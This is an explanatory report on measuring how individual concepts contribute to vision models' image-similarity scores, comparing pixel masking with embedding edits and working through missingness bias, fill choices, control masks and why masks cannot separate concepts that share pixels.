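# Attributing image similarity to single concepts: pixel edits and embedding edits compared

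## Similarity scores, concepts and explanation by removal

Image similarity attribution is the task of measuring how much each nameable property of two images contributes to a vision model's rating of how alike they are. Image search, face recognition and fashion recommendation depend on such ratings. A shop's system may match a striped shirt with a striped blouse, but the rating is a single number, and nobody can tell from it whether the stripes, the neckline or the plain studio background produced the match.

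The usual way to measure how much a concept contributes to the similarity score between two images is to remove the concept and see how far the score falls. Researchers do this by editing either an image's pixels or its embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes from the image. Covering pixels removes everything in the covered area, including other concepts. Editing the embedding can target a single concept, but it relies on an earlier breakdown of the embedding into concepts, which may combine several into one.

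### Embeddings and similarity scores

The vision models discussed here are neural networks that turn an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. An embedding is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Training places the vectors of similar examples close together, as Google's clustering lesson *Supervised similarity measure* describes, so two images can be compared by comparing their vectors. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with two functions. The embedding function g turns an image into a vector of d real numbers, and the similarity function f takes two such vectors and returns one number, the similarity score.

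Three choices of f are common. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. It shrinks as images become more alike, so its negative is used as the similarity score.

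A model with only two numbers per image can show the difference. Let image A have the embedding a = (3, 4) and image B the embedding b = (4, 3), both of length 5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with b doubled to (8, 6), which keeps its direction the same.

| Score | Calculation for a and b | Result | Result with b doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3×4 + 4×3 | 24 | 48 |
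| Cosine | 24 / (5×5) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Negative Euclidean distance | −√((3−4)² + (4−3)²) | −1.41 | −5.39 |

Doubling b makes the images twice as similar by the dot product, no more similar by the cosine, and less similar by distance. How much a concept contributes to similarity therefore depends on which score is used.

None of these scores is guaranteed to match how alike two images look to a person. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that learned embeddings can have a degree of freedom that leaves every dot product unchanged but makes the cosines arbitrary. The mismatch can be large for unnatural inputs. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports sparse images with no recognisable content that retrieve chosen targets in two widely used embedding spaces. An explanation of a similarity score therefore accounts only for the number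 the system computes, which may be a poor measure of how alike the pictures look.

### Removing a concept and reading the difference

In this report, a concept is a property or object that a person can name and that a model may represent. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods that link human vocabulary to the internals of neural networks, lists the kinds of concept that researchers look for in images: whole scenes, objects such as a person, parts such as a head or a leg, and attributes of objects such as material, texture and colour. "Wooden", "striped" and "green" are therefore concepts, just as "truck" is. A model may not respond to everything a person can name, and it may respond to patterns that nobody has a word for.

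Removal is one of the oldest ways of explaining what a model does. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods, including several of the most popular, all simulate the absence of some part of the input and record what happens to the output. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes the part, which behaviour of the model it watches, and how it boils the results down to a figure for each part. For the present subject the watched behaviour is the similarity score. The simplest way of boiling down is to remove one concept at a time and take the difference:

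importance of a concept = score with the concept − score without it

A positive importance means that the concept raised the similarity score. Pixel edits and embedding edits are two ways to remove the concept.

The logic of explanation by removal is older than machine learning. Covert and colleagues trace it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", and psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for imagining that an event didn't happen and asking whether the outcome would still have occurred. Mill's method requires the two cases being compared to agree in every circumstance except one. If they differ in two, we can attribute the change in outcome only to both together, because the comparison gives no way to divide it between them.

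In this report, an edit has isolation if it changes the target concept and leaves every other concept unchanged. Only then can the difference in score be attributed to the target.

The two-number model shows how an imprecise edit can distort a concept's measured importance. Suppose that the first entry of the embedding records how striped an image is and the second how red it is. Removing only the stripes from image A, at (3, 4), gives (0, 4). The dot product with b falls from 24 to 12, so the importance of the stripes is 12. If the edit also removes half of the red, the result is (0, 2) and the dot product falls to 6. The stripes then appear to have an importance of 18, but a third of that comes from the lost red.

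The cosine, by contrast, drops from 0.96 to 0.60 after both the clean edit and the careless one, because (0, 4) and (0, 2) point the same way. The negative distance is also the same after both edits, at −4.12. So one can't tell from the score alone whether an edit had isolation, and has to check how the edit changed the other concepts.

### Why a pair of images is harder to explain than one

Most explanation methods were developed for classification. A classifier takes one image and returns a score for a label such as "zebra", and a saliency map (a heatmap laid over the image) can mark the pixels that raised that score. A similarity score has no fixed label to explain, and the properties that matter in one image may change when it is compared with a different image.

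*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the embedding is a linear function of the input, the dot product between two embeddings splits exactly into a sum of terms, each multiplying one feature of the first image by one feature of the second. The difficulty arises because every term depends on both images. The paper extends this approach to deep networks, where it treats a pair of features as relevant when both are present and the model reacts to them jointly.

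A complete explanation of this kind therefore links places in one image to places in the other. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) draws the links as lines between patches of the two pictures, and *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) uses a matrix with locations in the query image as rows and locations in the retrieved image as columns. Such explanations quickly become large. For the related problem of matching an image with a caption, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, count 25,425 pairwise interactions for a model that cuts the image into 196 patches and the caption into 30 tokens. An ordinary heatmap keeps only one value per patch, so it doesn't show which places are linked.

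The importance that removal assigns to a concept also depends on the partner image. Suppose image A is again at (3, 4) but is now compared with an image C at (0, 3), which is red and has no stripes. Removing the stripes from A leaves the dot product at 12, because C has no stripes, so their importance is zero. The cosine rises from 0.80 to 1.00, which gives the stripes an importance of −0.20 because they made the two images less similar. The same stripes raised the score when A was compared with B.

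The effect of removing a feature also depends on whether one image or both are edited. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, describe two garments that a model treats as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. Covering the button on one garment lowers the score, but covering it on both raises the score again, even though the button was decisive all along.

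The same paper contains the best example of why a heatmap may not be enough. A model gives a high similarity score to a photograph of a necklace and a photograph of a ring. A heatmap over the first photograph highlights the necklace, which is correct but adds almost no information, because the necklace is the only object in the picture. The two match because they share a colour, and colour has no location of its own for a heatmap to highlight. Plummer and colleagues therefore pair each heatmap with a word for an attribute, such as "golden". The word can differ depending on which photograph is being explained. For example, the necklace may match the ring because it is golden, while the ring matches the necklace because it contains black.

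A user study tested whether the words help people. Participants saw three images and guessed which of two the model had scored as the better match for the third. On fashion photographs, people without any explanation guessed right 66.0% of the time, people with heatmaps 56.7%, and people with the attribute words 68.9%. Everyone who saw the fashion heatmaps called them helpful, even though people guessed less accurately with them than without any explanation. On animal photographs, heatmaps raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.8%, and the words alone raised it to 61.3%. The study was small (59 people and 50 sets of images), so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the fashion results fit the necklace example, where knowing which part of the clothing image the model responds to can leave a person with the wrong idea of what it responds to.

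### Concepts that share pixels, and two places to intervene

The gold and the necklace are co-localised concepts, which means they share all or most of their pixels. So are the stripes and the redness of a red striped shirt, or the wood and the shape of a chair. Colour, texture and material are normally co-localised with other concepts because they are always attributes of something. Objects are easier to remove individually. For example, a truck on the left of a picture and a dog on the right occupy separate areas, so either can be removed without the other.

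A pixel edit, also called an image-space perturbation, changes the image before the model processes it. To measure what the necklace contributes, one covers it with black, grey, white, noise, a blur or generated content, then computes a new embedding and a new score. This needs no access to the model's internals, and anyone can see what has been removed from the picture. But a mask covers an area, so hiding the necklace removes the gold, the shape of the chain and the shine of the metal together. Roberts and colleagues give this as a reason why masking can credit the wrong concept. The altered picture may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model normally receives, so part of the change in score may come from the black patch itself. Baniecki and colleagues encounter the same problem when they hide many patches at once, and their method can give more weight to masks that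 leave most of the input in place.

An embedding edit, or latent-space perturbation, changes the vector and not the image. The model processes the original photograph of the necklace, and the researcher then removes the part of its embedding that represents gold and recomputes the score. Because the edit does not depend on location, two concepts that share every pixel can in principle be tested separately. However, someone must first work out which part of the vector represents gold.

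A concept direction is a vector in embedding space that stands for one concept. Moving an image's embedding along the direction for stripes should make it more similar to the embeddings of striped things. The coefficient measures how strongly a direction is present in an image's embedding. For example, in a model whose embeddings have only two numbers, let the direction for stripes be (1, 0) and the direction for red be (0, 1). Image A, with embedding (3, 4), then has a coefficient of 3 for stripes and 4 for red. In real embeddings, the entries are not labelled, and a concept is usually spread over many of them.

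One way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier on labelled examples, for instance to separate the embeddings of striped images from those of other images. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, called a concept activation vector, serves as the direction for stripes. Plummer and colleagues use such vectors to judge which attributes matter to a similarity model in general. The method finds only concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled.

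The other way is to learn many concept directions at once, without labels. The list of directions, called a dictionary, is the same for every image, and adding up its directions in the right amounts approximately rebuilds any embedding. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and computes the amounts, called coefficients, for each embedding. It is called sparse because most of the coefficients are at or near zero. The embedding of a shirt might be rebuilt from a large amount of one direction, smaller amounts of a dozen others and none of the rest.

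People name the directions of a sparse autoencoder after it has been trained. Roberts and colleagues trained one with 1,500 directions on photographs of tops and shirts, and looked at the image patches in which each direction was strongest. The patches for direction 1184 showed stripes, so the researchers named it the stripe concept. Another direction seemed to follow the neckline, and a third seemed to follow the contrast between a garment and its background. Nobody had asked for a contrast direction, but it still affected the similarity scores.

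Removing a concept then means subtracting its direction, scaled by its coefficient, from the embedding. This can remove the gold and keep the necklace if the dictionary has a direction that represents only gold. If that direction also represents some of the shine of polished metal, the edit lacks isolation, just as a mask does, and the fault is harder to spot because there is no edited image to inspect. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what their edited embeddings would look like as images.

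## How to mask a region and measure the change

Masking needs no dictionary of concepts, only a region and a fill. Let x be the image to explain and y its partner, and let m be a mask, a grid with a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to hide. The edited image is

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·fill

and the importance of the hidden region is f(g(x), g(y)) − f(g(x′), g(y)), where g computes the embedding and f the score. The result depends on which region one hides, what one puts in its place, and whether one edits one image or both.

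### Choosing the region

The simplest method slides a square window across the image and hides the area under it at each position. Plummer and colleagues adapted several masking methods, including this one, from classification to similarity. They used 625 positions and a square that covered about 12% of the image.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, so its masks follow edges. It then deletes a random selection of superpixels, repeating this 1,000 times in Plummer and colleagues' version, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels remain. Each superpixel's weight in this model is its importance.

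RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides random blotches, regardless of the edges in the image. Plummer and colleagues drew 2,000 coarse grids of 8×8 cells, gave each cell an even chance of staying visible, and enlarged the grids smoothly to the size of the image. Each mask hides about half the image, so the effect of any one region can only be estimated by averaging over many masks.

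Suppose, for example, that a shirt's similarity score is 0.2, plus 0.5 if its stripes are visible and 0.2 if its collar is visible. The four possible masks are equally likely. The score is 0.9 with both parts visible, 0.7 with only the stripes, 0.4 with only the collar and 0.2 with neither. The average is 0.8 when the stripes are visible and 0.3 when they are hidden, so the stripes contribute 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the collar. A real image allows far more patterns than 2,000 masks can cover, so each average also contains some noise from the rest of the picture.

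A fourth method, called Mask, learns the mask by adjusting a coarse grid step by step to find a small area whose removal has a large effect on the score. Unlike the other three, it needs the model's gradients, which describe how the score responds to small changes in the input.

All four methods produce a heatmap of locations, so someone still has to identify the concept at each one. Another approach is to start with a part of the image that can be named. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline objects and their parts, ignoring pieces smaller than 1% of the image. For concepts found in the embedding, Roberts and colleagues masked the 10% of pixels where a concept's heatmap was strongest.

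Faces are convenient because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, use a landmark detector to divide each picture into 13 regions, such as an eye, a cheek or the background. Masking a large region tends to change the score more simply because it hides more pixels. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the change in score by a weight for each of the two faces, equal to the area of the picture divided by the area of the part. A part with a fifth of another part's area in both faces therefore counts 25 times as much for the same change in score. The ranking of the parts may depend on this correction as much as on the model.

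*Sim2Word* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains a similarity score with a heatmap, a numerical score and a list of the five most characteristic attributes, such as "pointy nose". Roberts and colleagues describe the underlying procedure as masking the input and observing the change in similarity. But a mask over the nose also hides its colour and shading, so the drop in score alone cannot justify the word "pointy".

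### Editing one image or both

Researchers usually use "query" for the image they want to explain and "reference" for the image they compare it with. They can mask the query alone or both images. Masking both takes more computation because every masked query has to be compared with every masked reference. Plummer and colleagues therefore used only 30 random masks on the reference, and RISE still took 5.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for masking the query alone.

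Masking both images can also hide the effect you want to measure. In Plummer and colleagues' button example, suppose both garments have the button, and the score is 0.9 when both buttons or neither are visible and 0.5 when only one is. Masking the button on the query alone lowers the score by 0.4, but masking it on both images leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose random masks independently hide the button on each garment half the time. When the query's button is hidden, the reference's button is also hidden in half the cases, so the average score is 0.7. When the query's button is visible, the average is again 0.7. The button therefore gets an importance of zero, even though only the button affects the score.

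Hiding the same part in both images causes a different problem, because the cosine then measures only how well the remaining parts agree. A shared concept can therefore look as if it had made the images less alike. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings for stripes and red, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. Removing the stripes from both leaves (0, 4) and (0, 3), which point the same way, so the cosine rises to 1.00. Removing the red from both also gives 1.00, so each concept gets an importance of −0.04, even though the two images have nothing else in common. Removing the stripes from A alone gave them an importance of 0.36.

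Doh and colleagues nevertheless mask both faces to find out whether the model treats two people's eyes as similar. They count the eyes as similar if the score falls when both pairs are masked, and as dissimilar if it rises. The example with stripes and red shows why a rise doesn't always mean the masked regions are dissimilar. The masks must also hide comparable things in both pictures, and Doh and colleagues recommend the method for frontal faces in similar poses.

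A compromise is to edit one image at a time, leaving the other intact, and add the two changes in score. Roberts and colleagues do this with embedding edits, and the same method works for masks. The result is the same whichever image comes first, and the special button gets an importance of 0.8, with 0.4 from each garment.

### Comparing the heatmaps

Plummer and colleagues tested the four heatmap methods on Polyvore Outfits, a collection of fashion product photographs, and on Animals with Attributes 2, which covers 50 kinds of animal. They drew 20,000 pairs of images from each.

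The deletion test removed pixels from the query in order of importance, 1% at a time, and recomputed the similarity score after each step. If the heatmap ranks the right pixels highest, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test started with a blank image and added pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

| Method | Images masked | Fashion: insertion (higher is better) | Fashion: deletion (lower is better) | Animals: insertion | Animals: deletion |
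|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Query only | 57.1 | 50.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| LIME | Query only | 55.6 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Learned mask | Query only | 56.1 | 51.8 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| RISE | Query only | 61.2 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Sliding window | Both | 56.6 | 51.1 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Learned mask | Both | 55.6 | 52.6 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| RISE | Both | 58.5 | 50.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

RISE with a fixed reference has the best result in three of the four columns. LIME has the best deletion result for animals, probably because a superpixel can contain a whole part of an animal. On clothes, the important feature may lie along an edge, such as the cut of a dress, and superpixels represent such features poorly.

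Plummer and colleagues conclude that a fixed reference generally works better. The evidence comes from the fashion pictures, where it won all six comparisons. On animals, masking both images won four of six, though mostly by less than a point. The button example shows how masking both images can go wrong, but the animal results suggest that it doesn't always.

These tests delete or insert pixels, so they can show whether a heatmap predicts the effect of masking. They cannot show that masking measures how much the hidden content contributes, because the fill that replaces it may also affect the score.

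### What the fill adds

Even if a region contains only one concept, masking it both removes that concept and adds the fill. Suppose the embedding has a third number that records dark rectangles, so image A is (3, 4, 0) and image B is (4, 3, 0). A black patch over the stripes turns A into (0, 4, 2). The cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.54, whereas removing the stripes without adding a patch would lower it only to 0.60. The measured importance of the stripes is therefore 0.42, of which 0.06 comes from the patch.

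Masking both images gives them a black patch in common, which adds to their similarity. The dot product is then 16, instead of the 12 that a clean removal would leave, so the stripes' measured importance is 8 instead of 12.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of error missingness bias. They studied classifiers, where the error is easy to see because the model produces a wrong label. They removed 16×16-pixel patches step by step from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One of their models was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Such networks slide small filters across the picture and cannot skip the removed patches, so the researchers painted them black.

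ResNet-50 often gave absurd labels to partly blacked-out images. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The crossword label is understandable, since scattered black squares resemble one. Across the whole set, randomly blacking out half of each image shifted the labels towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Blacking out a quarter was already enough to make the predictions mostly unrelated to what the image showed.

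Removing part of the content would also change some labels, so Jain and colleagues varied the order of removal. They removed patches at random, the most salient first, or the least salient first. The least salient patches tend to lie in the background, but blacking them out first still changed the labels quickly, so the black squares themselves must have caused much of the change.

The fill colour can also change the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches it ranked most important. For ResNet-50, the lists for different colours agreed barely more than random lists did. In a deletion test, removing patches in random order changed the network's labels about as quickly as removing them in LIME's order. Plummer and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet for their animal pictures, so the small differences between methods in the animal columns deserve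 little weight.

Masked pictures cause such errors because they are off-distribution. According to Roberts and colleagues, a 2021 study by Hase and colleagues warned that explanations become unreliable when the altered inputs no longer resemble real data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to detect brain tumours. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan could change its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour remained visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted even when the researchers left the central patches unmasked, where tumours were most likely to be.

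Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the frequencies are unchanged and grows as they move apart:

bias = Σ p′(class) × ln(p′(class) / p(class))

Here p is the share of clean images that the model assigns to a class, and p′ is the share of masked images it assigns to that class. If a model classifies half of the clean scans as healthy and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

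Similarity systems have no class labels, so this measure doesn't apply to them directly. But their embeddings come from the same kinds of network, and Roberts and colleagues measured how six fills shift the embeddings of current encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP.

### Fills that leave the concept behind

A less conspicuous fill may reduce missingness bias, but it can also preserve some of the content it was meant to remove. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results were much like those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but they could still roughly tell what was in a photograph when all of it was blurred, and a model may be able to as well. The measured importance of a blurred concept can therefore be too low.

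Filling the masked region with generated content has a similar weakness. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that the generating network can use the surroundings to restore what was hidden. If it replaces a masked wheel with another wheel, the similarity score may barely change, and one may wrongly conclude that the wheel didn't matter.

The model can also infer the missing concept from its surroundings. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the pixels for selected concepts, such as sea and freight in pictures of ships. The model still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original classes. Comparing the new embeddings with the vectors for the removed concepts showed that those concepts were still present. The paper attributes this to contextual cues, since a ship alone is enough for the encoder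 to represent some sea. A similarity test would then underestimate the sea's contribution, because removing its pixels had not removed it from the embedding.

The outline of the mask can also preserve information, and the more closely it follows the object, the more of the object's shape it can reveal. If one cuts a bird out of the sky exactly along its edge, the hole is shaped like a bird, and two pictures with such holes may still match because of that shape, whatever colour fills the holes. A rectangular mask doesn't trace the bird, but it covers more of the surrounding sky.

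In their 2024 face study, Doh and colleagues found that the choice of fill made little difference, though they showed this for only a few example pairs. Black and white masks produced nearly the same similarity maps, and random noise changed them slightly more. Fills that give similar results aren't necessarily neutral, since black and white patches can disturb the embedding in similar ways. They also masked both faces, so the two images shared the same fill in every test.

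### Leaving the region out

With a vision transformer, one can remove a region without choosing a fill. The network cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so one can delete the tokens for that region and pass on the rest.

Jain and colleagues tested this with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50. Even when they randomly removed half the image, the model's labels stayed evenly spread across the classes. When a label did change, the new one was usually related to the original. Since there was no fill colour, LIME's explanations no longer depended on it.

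Their most relevant test for isolation used 21,634 photographs containing people, from a dataset with a labelled box around each object. They removed the people, except for any area inside another object's box, and checked whether each model still recognised the other objects. The transformer's predictions for those objects changed less than ResNet-50's, so its advantage extended to photographs with several objects, where a mask should remove one object without affecting the others.

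Painting patches black also caused less bias in the transformer than in ResNet-50, but more than deleting the tokens did. Sridhar and colleagues used black patches, which helps explain why they still found a strong bias in a transformer in 2026. One therefore has to both use a transformer and change how it processes the image, which is impossible if a company provides only similarity scores.

Deleting tokens has limits even with full access. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch should be hidden, which removes slightly too much when the mask doesn't follow the patch grid. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the shape of the gap may still be recoverable.

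Convolutional networks need another approach. Grobrügge and colleagues adapt a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi that sends the mask through the network together with the image. At each layer, the network discards values that depend only on hidden pixels and keeps those that depend on visible ones. The filters in the first layers cover small areas, so most values there depend only on hidden pixels or only on visible ones.

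Masking is difficult at the edge of the region, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels. Discarding every value computed there would shrink the visible area at each layer, while keeping them all could let hidden content through. Balasubramanian and Feizi pad the edge with averages of nearby visible pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues found this unsuitable for tightly outlined objects, because the padding around a car tyre, for example, could turn it into a uniform patch with no recognisable shape.

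They therefore apply the mask after the first layer has processed the full image. In ResNet-50, the first filter is 7×7 pixels, so the network receives a narrow band of context around the visible segment. This band preserves the shape of a small object, but around a large background segment it would reveal the outline of whatever had been cut out, so they shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image by the width of the filter. Their method keeps one segment and hides the rest. Removing an object therefore means keeping the background, which can reveal the object's outline.

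Training can also make masks less disruptive. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, much of the bias disappeared. But the resulting explanation describes the retrained network, and the original may rely on different features.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add a small linear correction to its class scores, trained to make the output for a masked image match the model's prediction for the original. The correction improved explanations for brain scans, and separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single one. Applying the idea to embeddings would be riskier, because a correction trained to move a masked image's embedding back to the original could also undo the change caused by removing the concept.

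### A control mask

If one has no access to the model's internals, one can at least estimate the effect of the fill. A control mask has the same size, shape and fill as the mask over the concept but covers a part of the image that should be irrelevant. Subtracting the change it causes gives a corrected importance:

corrected importance = drop from masking the concept − drop from the control mask

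In the three-number example, a black patch on an empty part of image A leaves the stripes and the red intact and turns the embedding into (3, 4, 2). The cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.89, a drop of 0.07. Masking the stripes caused a drop of 0.42, so their corrected importance is 0.42 − 0.07 = 0.35, close to the 0.36 for a clean removal. The two values differ slightly because the effects of separate changes on a cosine don't simply add up.

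Jain and colleagues applied the same principle when they removed the least salient patches first, which shows how much a network reacts to black squares where little of importance is missing. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) compared similarity scores after hiding parts of one face in each of 350 pairs, first in order of estimated importance and then in random order. They divided the face in three ways, two with 13 parts and one with 30. Every method of ranking the parts beat the random order at some point, and LIME did best overall. The fill was the same in both orders, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The size of the parts might explain it, because a random order can hide small parts where the ranked order hides large ones.

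The effect of a control mask depends on its position and fill. Polyvore's product photographs usually have white backgrounds, so a white control patch beside a garment changes nothing, while the same patch on the garment leaves a hole with visible edges. A black patch stands out more against the white background than it would on a dark coat. Trying several positions and fills gives a range for the error. If the drop in similarity from masking the concept lies within that range, it is too small to attribute to the concept.

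## Why a mask cannot separate two concepts in the same pixels

A control mask can correct for the effect of the fill, but not for a second concept under the same mask. On a red striped shirt, any patch that hides the stripes also hides the red. The resulting drop in the similarity score reflects the loss of both concepts, and masking alone cannot separate their contributions.

### Which concepts share pixels

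Images with a label on every pixel show how often concepts share the same pixels. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so any mask hides at least one colour. Most other labels apply to an outlined area, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017).

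Attributes of one object, such as a shirt's colour and pattern, occupy the same pixels. The shirt's shape is defined by its outline and has no pixels of its own. Size is even harder to locate. *Explaining in Style* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that tells lions from cheetahs partly by the size of their eyes. A heatmap can mark the eyes, but it can't show that their size is what matters. A mask over the eyes removes them entirely, including both their size and their colour.

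When one concept is part of another, as a leg is part of a cat, every pixel of the part also belongs to the whole. A mask can hide the leg and keep most of the cat, but it always removes some of the cat too, and hiding the whole cat also hides the leg. If a part fills most of the whole, the overlap can be nearly total. *LCE* (Kong, Gong and Wang, 2024) explains classifiers of breast ultrasound images by treating each region that a segmentation network outlines as a concept. When two regions overlap by more than 90%, it discards the smaller one. This prevents two nearly identical masks from receiving separate scores, but it also leaves whatever distinguished the smaller region without a score of its own.

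Two objects can also overlap. When an opaque object is in front of another, each pixel shows only one of them, so a tightly outlined mask can separate them, although its edge still reveals the masked object's shape. A reflection in a shop window is harder to separate because the same pixels show both the reflected street and the goods behind the glass.

Some concepts have no compact location. A smile occupies a few regions of the face, but the signs of youth are spread across all of it, so a mask for youth would have to cover the smile too. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, edited photographs of faces until a classifier's prediction of whether the person was smiling or young changed. A face recognition network matched 98.3% of the faces to the original person after the edits for smiling and 95.3% after the edits for youth. Jeanneret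 and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how widely each attribute spreads, though they did not test this.

### What the measured drop contains

Suppose a mask hides exactly two concepts, A and B. The drop in the similarity score then has four parts:

measured drop = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B + effect of the fill

The effect of A is how much A adds to the score when B is absent, and the effect of B is how much B adds when A is absent. The interaction is how much A and B add together, minus the sum of those two effects. For example, it is positive if red stripes add more to the score than red alone and stripes alone add in total.

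Suppose a red striped shirt is compared with another garment. The stripes contribute 0.20 to the similarity score and the red contributes 0.05, with no interaction between them, and the fill lowers the score by 0.03. Masking the shirt then lowers the score by 0.20 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.28. A test of the stripes would give an importance of 0.28, which is 40% too high. A test of the red would use the same mask and also give 0.28, more than five times the true value.

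A perfect control mask would remove the effect of the fill and reduce the figure to 0.25, but that figure would still combine the two concepts. Many other combinations produce the same drop, as the table shows. Its last column gives the importance of the stripes, which equals their effect plus the interaction, because removing either concept also removes the interaction.

| Effect of stripes | Effect of red | Interaction | Effect of fill | Drop from masking the shirt | Drop from removing only the stripes |
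|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

In the third row, the red makes the garments less similar, perhaps because the other garment is blue. Masking does not show this effect, because the loss in similarity from the red cancels part of the gain from the stripes.

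The interaction is rarely zero when the score is a cosine, even if the model represents the two concepts independently. Suppose two identical shirts have the embedding (2, 2, 1), whose numbers stand for stripes, red and everything else. Their cosine is 1. Removing the stripes from one shirt gives (0, 2, 1) and a cosine of 0.75, a drop of 0.25. Removing only the red lowers the cosine by the same amount. Removing both gives (0, 0, 1) and a cosine of 0.33, a drop of 0.67, which is well above the sum of the separate drops. The effect of each concept, when added alone to (0, 0, 1), is 0.41, and their interaction is −0.16. The interaction arises because the cosine divides by the vector's length, which depends on every concept. So even if two edits isolated the concepts perfectly, the resulting importances would not add up to the drop from the mask.

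### Why more masks do not help

In the earlier example of random masking, averaging over many masks correctly separated a shirt's stripes from its collar because some masks hid one and not the other. When the same fabric is both striped and red, any mask that hides the stripes also hides the red, so averaging cannot separate them.

A regression makes the difficulty explicit. Let mask j hide a share Aⱼ of the stripes and a share Bⱼ of the red, and assume an additive model, in which each concept loses its contribution in proportion to how much of it one hides. After correcting for the fill,

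drop from mask j = a × Aⱼ + b × Bⱼ + error

where a and b are the unknown contributions of the stripes and the red. Suppose three masks hide all of the shirt, half of it and a fifth of it, and the drops are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.05. The three equations are a + b = 0.25, 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.125 and 0.2a + 0.2b = 0.05. Dividing the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.2 turns both into the first. The columns for stripes and red are identical, so the data determine the sum a + b and nothing else. Two thousand masks would reduce the error in that sum, but they would still leave the split open.

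Statistical software may return a split anyway. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, gives two identical columns equal shares, here about 0.125 each. Plummer and colleagues use the lasso in their version of LIME. It penalises the absolute size of coefficients, so every division of the same total into two positive parts has the same penalty, and there is no unique answer. The reported numbers depend on the penalty or the software and do not measure how the encoder weighs stripes against red.

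If two concepts overlap only partly, the regression can separate them, but at a price. Under the additive model with independent errors, the variance of the estimate of a is

variance = σ² / (n × s² × (1 − r²))

where σ² is the variance of the error, n the number of masks, s² the variance of the coverage of A from mask to mask, and r the correlation between the coverages of A and B. The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the price of the overlap. It is 1 if the coverages are uncorrelated, about 5.3 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99. At the highest of these correlations, 2,000 masks determine the individual contributions only as precisely as 40 masks with uncorrelated coverage would.

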